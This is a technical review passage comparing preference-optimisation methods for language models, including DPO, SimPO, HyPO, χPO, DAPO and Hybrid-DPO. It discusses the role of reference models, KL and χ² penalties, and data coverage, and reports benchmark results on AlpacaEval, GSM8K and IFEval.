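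The damage varied by task. SimPO's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.4 points in these settings, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 2 to 14 points. Meng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the losses in mathematics, including the choice of training data and a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and testing. Another is that a preference loss can widen the gap between two responses without making the better one more likely. This is particularly harmful in mathematics, where a wrong solution may differ from a right one by a single token, as "2 + 2 = 5" does from "2 + 2 = 4". Lowering the probability of the tokens the two solutions share then makes the right one less likely too.

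The learning rate affected knowledge as well as arithmetic. In a separate test of Llama-3-Instruct without worked examples in the prompt, the MMLU score rose from 61.7 to 62.6 after SimPO training at 4 × 10⁻⁷, but fell to 54.9 at 10⁻⁶.

### Coverage

DPO's losses on GSM8K raise the question of what its reference model protects. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study this through coverage, or how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might write. They assume the comparisons come from the reference model's responses and consider the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). When the ratio is large, the policy writes the response y much more often than it appears in the dataset.

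Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant C for every possible policy and every response. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO. If DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the objective J falls short of its maximum by at most a constant times C√ε. They also show that DPO can fail completely without global coverage.

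Their counterexample has three responses, but the reference model generates only y₁ and y₂. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both. With β = 0.1, each then has exp(−0.1/0.1) = 37% of its optimal probability. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to y₃, which the reference model never generates, so the KL divergence and the penalty in J are infinite. Because the two errors are equal, they cancel in every comparison and don't change the DPO loss.

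Online RLHF does better because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own outputs. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. Only policies within that bound matter, so local coverage is enough. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline comparison losses share DPO's weakness. If they are right, SimPO loses less than it seems to by dropping the reference model, because DPO's safeguard was already incomplete.

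Global coverage never holds in a useful form for text. It must cover every possible policy, including one that always writes the string least likely under the reference model. There are e^216 strings of 20 tokens, so that string has a reference probability of at most e^−216. C is therefore at least e^216, which makes the guarantee for DPO vacuous on any real dataset. DPO still often works because training starts at the reference model and doesn't reach most policies.

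Song and colleagues point out that the guarantee for RLHF can also be weak. A policy with a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference model can still give a 10% probability to a response that the reference model writes about once in e^83 attempts. They suspect that the KL penalty is too weak to give the strongest kind of guarantee, which would require good coverage of only the best policy.

Their remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs, but also samples responses from the current policy and penalises their KL divergence from the reference model. The new responses need no labels or reward model. Song and colleagues tested it on TL;DR with three seeds, using GPT-4 as the judge:

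| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The explicit penalty reduced drift by 29% to 40% and improved the summaries. Training the 2.8B model for five passes instead of one increased drift, but less with HyPO than with DPO. The gains were smaller when the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained for general chat. HyPO scored 30.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4 for DPO. On GSM8K, both ended about one point below the original model.

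HyPO and DPO both have a reference model, but HyPO also applies it to fresh samples, which accounts for its advantage over DPO. Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs also used fresh samples but had no reference model to compare them with. Controlling drift seems to require both fresh samples and a reference model.

### Is KL divergence itself too weak?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for offline data even when a method applies it exactly. They want a method to be pessimistic, which means discounting a high estimated reward more heavily when less data supports it. KL divergence averages a logarithm, which grows slowly, so making a rare response a thousand times as likely adds only 6.9 to its log ratio.

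Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

Up to constants, the χ² divergence equals the average of the ratio z = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses, which also measures how poorly the dataset covers the policy. χ² preference optimisation (χPO) changes one part of the DPO loss, replacing log z with z + log z. It keeps the logarithm because χ² alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which would break the derivation. χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to limit its size.

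With β = 0.1 and rewards that span a range of R = 5, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to e^50 times as likely as it was before training. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β, or 51 times.

In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the KL penalty gave the garbled response 84% of the probability. Solving z + log z = (r − constant)/β for the same rewards gives 0.2% to the plain response, 92.4% to the helpful one and 7.4% to the garbled one. Part of this improvement comes from a stronger total penalty, but KL alone cannot match it, because the most it can give the helpful response at any β is 79%. Raising β from there leaves too much probability on the plain response, and lowering it puts too much on the garbled one. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which χPO succeeds but DPO, at every β, either overoptimises or holds the policy back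 too much.

Their main theorem gives χPO the guarantee that Song and colleagues doubted a KL penalty could provide. With n comparisons, the policy's expected reward falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most an amount proportional to √(coverage/n). Coverage here is calculated only for that competitor, so poor data about bad policies does not weaken the guarantee. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not give this guarantee unless the set of available policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet. The GSM8K results are consistent with this, because a supervised term can help a model retain skills without making it robust to errors in the reward.

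The theorem has two limitations. Its constant includes exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β also depends on how well the data cover the competitor, which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data. The practical evidence is also unsettled. Çağatan and Akgün write that they could not reproduce the results for χ² regularisation, but they give no details of what they tried.

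If Huang and colleagues are right, offline methods need to rely on the reference model more than DPO does. The penalty that Huang and colleagues propose depends on the reference model's probabilities for rare responses, which SimPO does not use.

### Training without a penalty when a program checks the answer

The strongest evidence against all these arguments comes from reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open pretrained model, on 17,000 mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Its algorithm, also called DAPO, is a modified form of the group-based algorithm GRPO. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program scored each one +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 otherwise.

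With DAPO, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from almost zero to 50%. An earlier model that DeepSeek trained from the same starting point reached 47% after twice as many steps. DAPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, as did Çağatan and Akgün when their policies failed with an entropy bonus, although the models and batch sizes were very different.

The result shows that large-scale training can succeed without a KL penalty, but not that removing the penalty helped. The DAPO paper reports how accuracy rose from 30% with plain GRPO as five changes were added one at a time, but removing the KL term is not one of them. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping problems on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, since these provide no learning signal.

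Their stated reason for dropping the penalty is that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty could hinder training, but not why drift should be harmless. Their choice of reward explains the rest. They avoid a learned reward model because such models can be exploited, and instead use a program that compares two integers, which is much harder to exploit.

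In the three-response example, the garbled response was a problem only because the reward model gave it 1.5. Unless it happened to end with the right answer, a program that checked answers would give it −1, and no prior would be needed to keep it rare. The uniform prior's main weakness is that it offers no protection against overrated responses, which matters much less when few responses are overrated.

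A checkable reward also changes the effect of the KL penalty. Because every correct solution earns the same reward, the tilted reference raises the odds of a correct solution by a factor of exp(2/β) without changing the relative probabilities of the correct solutions. As β approaches zero, the tilted reference approaches the reference model's distribution over correct solutions instead of collapsing onto one response. If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a policy that always solves it can have a KL divergence from the reference of only log 100, or 4.6 nats. Accuracy alone does not require a larger divergence, but policies that learn a new, much longer style of reasoning do have one.

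Without any penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, including one that writes nonsense before a correct answer. The starting model and the details of training then determine which of these the policy becomes. The DAPO team, for example, found that very long solutions often contained gibberish and repeated words, which plain GRPO did too little to discourage because it gives each token in a long response less weight. Entropy and response length rose unhealthily until the team weighted all tokens equally. The team also penalized solutions that came close to the limit of 20,480 tokens.

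Early in the project they had the opposite problem. Entropy fell quickly, and the model's solutions to the same problem were sometimes nearly identical. They traced this to clipping. With the usual range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further and kept the solutions more varied.

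Clipping still limited how much the policy could change in each round of updates, but it doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. A token whose probability grew by 28% per round would take 54 rounds to go from one in a million to one in two. This agrees with Çağatan and Akgün's finding that even extremely tight clipping did not stop the 2.8B model from drifting.

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason in very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. The experiments in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) use DAPO's objective by default, and their reward depends only on whether the final answer matches exactly.

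The argument does not extend to the tasks RLHF was developed for. No program can check whether a summary is faithful or a reply is tactful, and using a learned judge brings back the errors that the KL penalty guards against. An answer checker also does not protect abilities that it never tests. The DAPO team evaluated their model only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether it became worse at anything else.

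## Should the reference model's own ranking of two responses count?

In DPO, the reference model affects the loss through only one number for each pair of responses, and the ranking that number implies often differs from the annotators' ranking.

### One number per pair

Write Δ for the policy's margin on a pair, log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and Δ_ref for the reference margin. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(βΔ − βΔ_ref)

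The reference model affects training only through its margin between these two responses, not through its separate probabilities for them or its probabilities for other responses. Two reference models with the same margins on the training pairs would produce identical training runs from the same starting point.

SimPO's loss is similar to DPO's, but it divides each log probability by length and subtracts a fixed γ instead of βΔ_ref. In the earlier example, the reference margin was −15, so DPO with β = 0.1 subtracts −1.5, which adds 1.5 to the policy's scaled margin. SimPO with γ = 1.6 subtracts 1.6 for this pair and every other, so the length-normalized margin needed to reach a given loss is the same for all pairs. Under DPO, the policy needs a smaller margin on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly and a larger one on pairs that it ranks correctly.

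Çağatan and Akgün suggest that this difference may be small in practice. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average reference margin of each batch stayed in a relatively narrow range. They infer that in offline training a reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin rather than strongly control the policy's distribution. If that held generally, a developer could replace the reference model with a well-chosen constant and lose little. DPO's stability would then come mostly from its starting point and learning rate, which a reference-free method can share.

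Batch averages cannot establish this because they hide the variation between pairs. Yang and colleagues' reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 46.7, but the average over a batch of 64 such pairs would have a standard deviation of only 5.8. With β = 0.1, a typical pair's margin would shift the quantity inside σ by 4.7, about three times SimPO's γ. Margins probably vary less for short summaries than for chat answers, whose lengths differ more.

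Çağatan and Akgün also point out that a reference model may adapt its margin to the difficulty of each pair, which a constant margin cannot do. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline overoptimisation.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

A margin that varies between pairs is useful only if the variation carries good information. Judged by the preference labels, it looks worse than random guessing. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B that Liu and colleagues used as a reference gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback validation pairs, and Tulu 2 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, did so in 43.9%.

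DPO with β = 0.1 raised these figures to just 49.5% and 46.2%, although the implicit rewards ranked 71.8% and 77.3% of the pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues cite Chen and others (2024), who found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's order.

A better reference model does not remove the problem. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, computed margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, a fine-tuned one, and one trained further with SimPO. The stronger models ranked more pairs correctly, but even the SimPO-trained model ranked the rejected response higher in about 45% of them.

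Some of these errors come from length. Yuan and colleagues ranked responses by total log probability, which falls with every token, and preferred answers in UltraFeedback tend to be longer. SimPO trains a model to rank responses by average log probability, so ranking by totals does not measure what that model learned.

Yuan and colleagues argue that wrongly ranked pairs make DPO stop learning too early, a failure they call premature satisfaction. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)), which shrinks once the policy's margin exceeds the reference margin. In their example, β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has risen to −1. The policy still makes the rejected response more likely, but the weight has already fallen to 0.12. The plain reference-free loss would give the pair a weight of 0.73. (The paper at one point defines β as the inverse of the KL weight,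 but its DPO loss and optimal policy use β as here.)

How much this matters depends on β. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out how the margin of a single pair grows under DPO when training takes very small steps. If u = exp(β(Δ − Δ_ref)), then after training time t

u + log u = β²t + constant

The same equation describes the plain reference-free loss with Δ_ref set to zero. Suppose both losses start from a reference model whose margin is −50. DPO takes about 25 times as long as the plain loss to make the preferred response the more likely one when β = 0.1, but only about 1.3 times as long when β = 0.01. Real training is more complicated because all pairs share the same parameters, but the calculation suggests that much of the problem comes from setting β too high.

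### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the reference margin when it is negative:

−log σ(β(Δ − max{0, Δ_ref}))

They call this Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, though it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name. When the reference model ranks the two responses as the label does, the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise it is the plain reference-free loss, so in the example above the weight returns to 0.73.

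The change also alters the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. Suppose people prefer each of two responses equally often, but the reference model makes one k times as likely as the other. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy keeps that ratio, and the plain loss is lowest at a ratio of 1. Hybrid-DPO's loss is lowest at √k, because it includes the reference margin only when the preferred response is also the likelier one under the reference model.

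The three-response example shows the advantage and the cost. These are the best ratios for each loss with β = 1, if annotators compare each pair many times and we fit the pairs separately:

| Ratio of probabilities | DPO | Hybrid-DPO | Plain reference-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful to plain | 1.13 | 2.22 | 2.72 |
| Helpful to garbled | 17.6 | 1.38 | 0.61 |

Annotators prefer the helpful response to the plain one, and the reference model ranks them the other way only because plain answers are common, so discounting its ranking is an improvement. But annotators also slightly prefer the garbled response to the helpful one, and there the reference model's opposite ranking is correct. Hybrid-DPO discounts this ranking in the same way and loses most of the protection it provides. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise when the reference model's ranking is right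 and the label is wrong.

The cleanest test compares Hybrid-DPO with DPO on Llama-3-Base, using the same fine-tuned reference, starting point and settings, including β = 0.01. The policy's own probabilities ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly with Hybrid-DPO and 55.9% with DPO. Hybrid-DPO scored 28.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3 for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. Adding a supervised term to DPO instead raised its score to only 26.1, even with the best of five weights.

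The gain is somewhat surprising given the low β. When the policy reaches a margin of zero, a pair with a reference margin of −50 still has a weight of 0.38 under DPO, compared with 0.5 under the plain loss. Premature satisfaction could therefore be severe only for pairs with much more negative reference margins. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger push on all the clipped pairs, which a different β or learning rate might partly reproduce.

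The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, comes from a fuller version of the method that replaces the fine-tuned reference with a SimPO-trained model and requires an extra margin of 10 on every pair. Producing that reference takes a complete SimPO run. On Llama-3-Base, clipping alone accounts for 4.5 points of the total gain of 10.4. Adding the extra margin to the clipped loss brings the score to 29.3, and also using the better reference brings it to 34.7. The ablation does not include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so it does not show whether clipping still helps once the reference is better.

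On GSM8K, the full version of the method scored 1 to 5 points below DPO in three of the four settings. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues' claim that the method maintains or improves performance on every other task they tested relative to the baselines. Its average over six benchmarks was higher than DPO's in three of the four settings.

### Does a better ranking mean better answers?

The case against the reference model depends on the assumption that a good policy gives the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues describe their agreement rate, the share of pairs for which this is true, as mirroring the decision a model makes when it generates text. But a model generates text by drawing one response from an enormous number, not by choosing between two finished responses.

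Suppose a model answers a question well 99.9% of the time, with its probability spread evenly over e^200 good answers of 200 tokens each. The other 0.1% of the time, it writes the same short refusal. Each good answer then has a probability of about e^−200, and the refusal about e^−6.9. If an annotator prefers one of the good answers to the refusal, the model ranks the pair wrongly by 193 nats, even though users almost never see the refusal. To correct the ranking, training would have to make that one answer vastly more likely, or the refusal so rare that no user would see it.

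Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. They trained Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B with DPO at five values of β. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and "ranked correctly" means that the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability:

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranked correctly | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranked correctly |
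|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

Each time β is lowered, the policy ranks more pairs correctly, but its answers improve only at first and then get worse. At β = 0.005, the Tulu model ranks 68% of pairs correctly while its output is unusable. Mistral trained with the plain reference-free loss at its best weight also ranked more pairs correctly than Mistral trained with DPO (69.7% compared with 60.5%), but its answers scored 3.4 points lower.

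Ranking is still relevant. Both models gave their best answers when they ranked somewhat more than half the pairs correctly, and they did worse when β = 0.1 kept them closer to the reference. But a model can reach a ranking accuracy of 70% through changes that do harm elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β concentrated large changes on a small set of tokens. They note that a fall of 10 in a token's average log probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely, and that a constraint on whole responses does little to prevent such extremes.

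The best β was well below the 0.1 that earlier work had used for both models, and close to values that caused damage. For Tulu, 0.01 was already too low, and halving it made the output degenerate. Liu and colleagues report a similar trend for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

DPO's sensitivity to β also affects how it compares with ORPO. ORPO's published score of 14.7 beat the 13.4 of Zephyr, an earlier Mistral model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but DPO reached 16.25 with β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard, so the comparison does not establish that DPO is better, though it does show that a tenfold change in β can shift the score by more than the gap between the two methods.

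### Stronger reference models

If the reference margin carries useful information, a better model should supply better margins. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the loss and the starting policy the same and replacing only the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination, with the value of β that produced it:

| Reference model | Its own score | Mistral 7B policy | Tulu 2 7B policy |
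|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

These results suggest that a constant could not replace the reference margin. Only Δ_ref changed between the rows, yet Mistral's best score varied by almost five points. Tulu did worse with the Mistral reference than before preference training, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or below.

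The strongest reference was not the best one for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model has to be similar to the policy. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 comes from the same base model as the Mistral policy, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, an earlier member of the Llama family. A shared tokeniser does not seem necessary, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different ones. But Tulu gained only 0.7 points from the Llama reference, and four combinations are too few to test an explanation that Liu and colleagues formed after seeing the results. They say the field needs a way to measure compatibility.

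With β = 10, the loss is almost flat once the policy's margin exceeds the reference margin by half a nat, where the gradient weight is below 1%. Training therefore mostly raises the policy's margins to those of the reference model and little further. At that setting, the Mistral policy still reached 18.74 with the other Mistral model as its reference. The policy was probably learning as much from the reference model's preferences as from the labels, as in distillation. Its best score of 20.25 was close to the reference model's own 20.55.

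### Updating the reference during training

A developer can also improve the reference by replacing it with the current policy as training goes on. Gorbatovski and others (2024) call this method trust-region DPO and found that it improves on DPO. Each full replacement makes Δ_ref equal to Δ again. This returns the gradient weight to 0.5 and again pushes a wrongly ranked pair toward the correct order.

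Xu and colleagues tested periodic replacement of the reference on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, using the model's own mathematics solutions. With a frozen reference, the policy ranked 50% of held-out pairs correctly. Replacing the reference every 2,000 steps raised this to 68%, and every 200 steps to 73%, close to SimPO's 75%.

The result shows that a frozen reference slows the reversal of wrongly ranked pairs. It does not show that the solutions improved, because the experiment again measured only how the model ranks responses by probability. As in RLHF, frequently replacing the reference has much the same effect as lowering β. DPO used β = 0.1 here, so a frozen reference with a lower β might have closed part of the gap.

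### Later head-to-head tests

Yuan and colleagues compared DPO, trust-region DPO and SimPO in the four settings of the original SimPO experiments. They tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method they trained, and chose between them by validation loss. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score:

| Setting | DPO | Trust-region DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO (full version) |
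|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.6 / 7.9 | 24.9 / 9.5 | 27.3 / 11.2 | 32.8 / 13.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 36.5 / 18.2 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 38.9 / 25.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | 24.3 / 23.0 | 31.8 / 31.0 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 34.7 / 33.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 46.7 / 32.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 | 49.5 / 35.2 |

With the smaller models, SimPO beat DPO in every comparison, as it had in 2024, and led by 3 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2. This is not a fully independent replication, because Yuan and colleagues reused some of the models that Meng and colleagues had released. With the larger Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, SimPO led by 52.1 to 50.4 on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed by 33.9 to 35.5 on Arena-Hard.

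The results table gives a single score for each method and doesn't report variation across random seeds. Scores for the same method also differ a good deal between papers. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, DPO scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2 in this table and 26.8 in the SimPO paper. That gap is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in any setting in either paper.

Trust-region DPO outperformed DPO in all four settings and scored slightly higher than SimPO in both Llama settings. It keeps DPO's loss and differs only in updating the reference, so its gains over DPO can be attributed to those updates. The results suggest that part of SimPO's advantage over DPO comes from DPO's outdated reference, and that updating the reference is an alternative to dropping it.

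Xu and colleagues ran five seeds for each method, a stronger design in that respect. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, updating only small adapters, and tested them on IFEval, which measures instruction-following without an AI judge. They used default settings rather than tuning each method. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
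|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 52.6 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 | 60.6 ± 0.8 | 60.9 ± 0.2 | 51.2 ± 7.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.3 | 71.9 ± 0.6 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 49.5 ± 6.2 |

SimPO's lead over DPO is about five standard errors for the DeepSeek model, three for Ministral and less than one for Qwen. Xu and colleagues attribute the average lead of 1.2 points to removing the reference model, but their comparison cannot support this because SimPO also adds length normalisation and a target margin. DPO ran at β = 0.1, ten times the best value Liu and colleagues found for Mistral, so tuning β might have removed a lead this small. ORPO also has no reference model, and it scored 9 to 21 points below supervised fine-tuning.

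Xu and colleagues also report how often each policy gave the preferred response the higher probability. On UltraFeedback, SimPO led DPO by 5 to 8 points on this measure, several times its lead on IFEval. When they added supervised fine-tuning before preference training, the lead shrank to 0.2 points for the DeepSeek model and 3.2 for Ministral.

The methods differed much more in drift than in quality. In one experiment, SimPO diverged 82 times as far from the starting model as DPO did. The reference margin evidently kept the policy closer to the starting model, whether or not the reference model's rankings were right.

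An experiment can isolate the effect of the reference margin only if it holds the rest of the loss constant. Liu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with the plain loss does this, and the results favour using the reference model. But the plain loss also made the answers far longer, so the reference margin may have helped mainly by correcting for length, which SimPO corrects for in a different way.

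The ablations in the original SimPO paper let us compare length-normalised losses that differ only in the margin they subtract. With Mistral-Base, the reference margin did about as well as SimPO's fixed margin, and both beat using no margin by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral-Instruct, the reference margin scored about 9 points lower than no margin, although the versions may not have been tuned equally thoroughly.

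The harm may arise because the Mistral-Instruct pairs came from the model itself. Its margin between two of its own answers mostly reflects which one is more typical of its writing, and that may have little to do with quality.

RainbowPO, by Zhao and others (2025), normalises for length and mixes the reference model's margin with a constant one. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it scored within about a point of SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in three settings and 2.7 points below it in Mistral-Instruct. With length normalisation in place, adding the reference model's rankings to a constant margin made little difference to answer quality.
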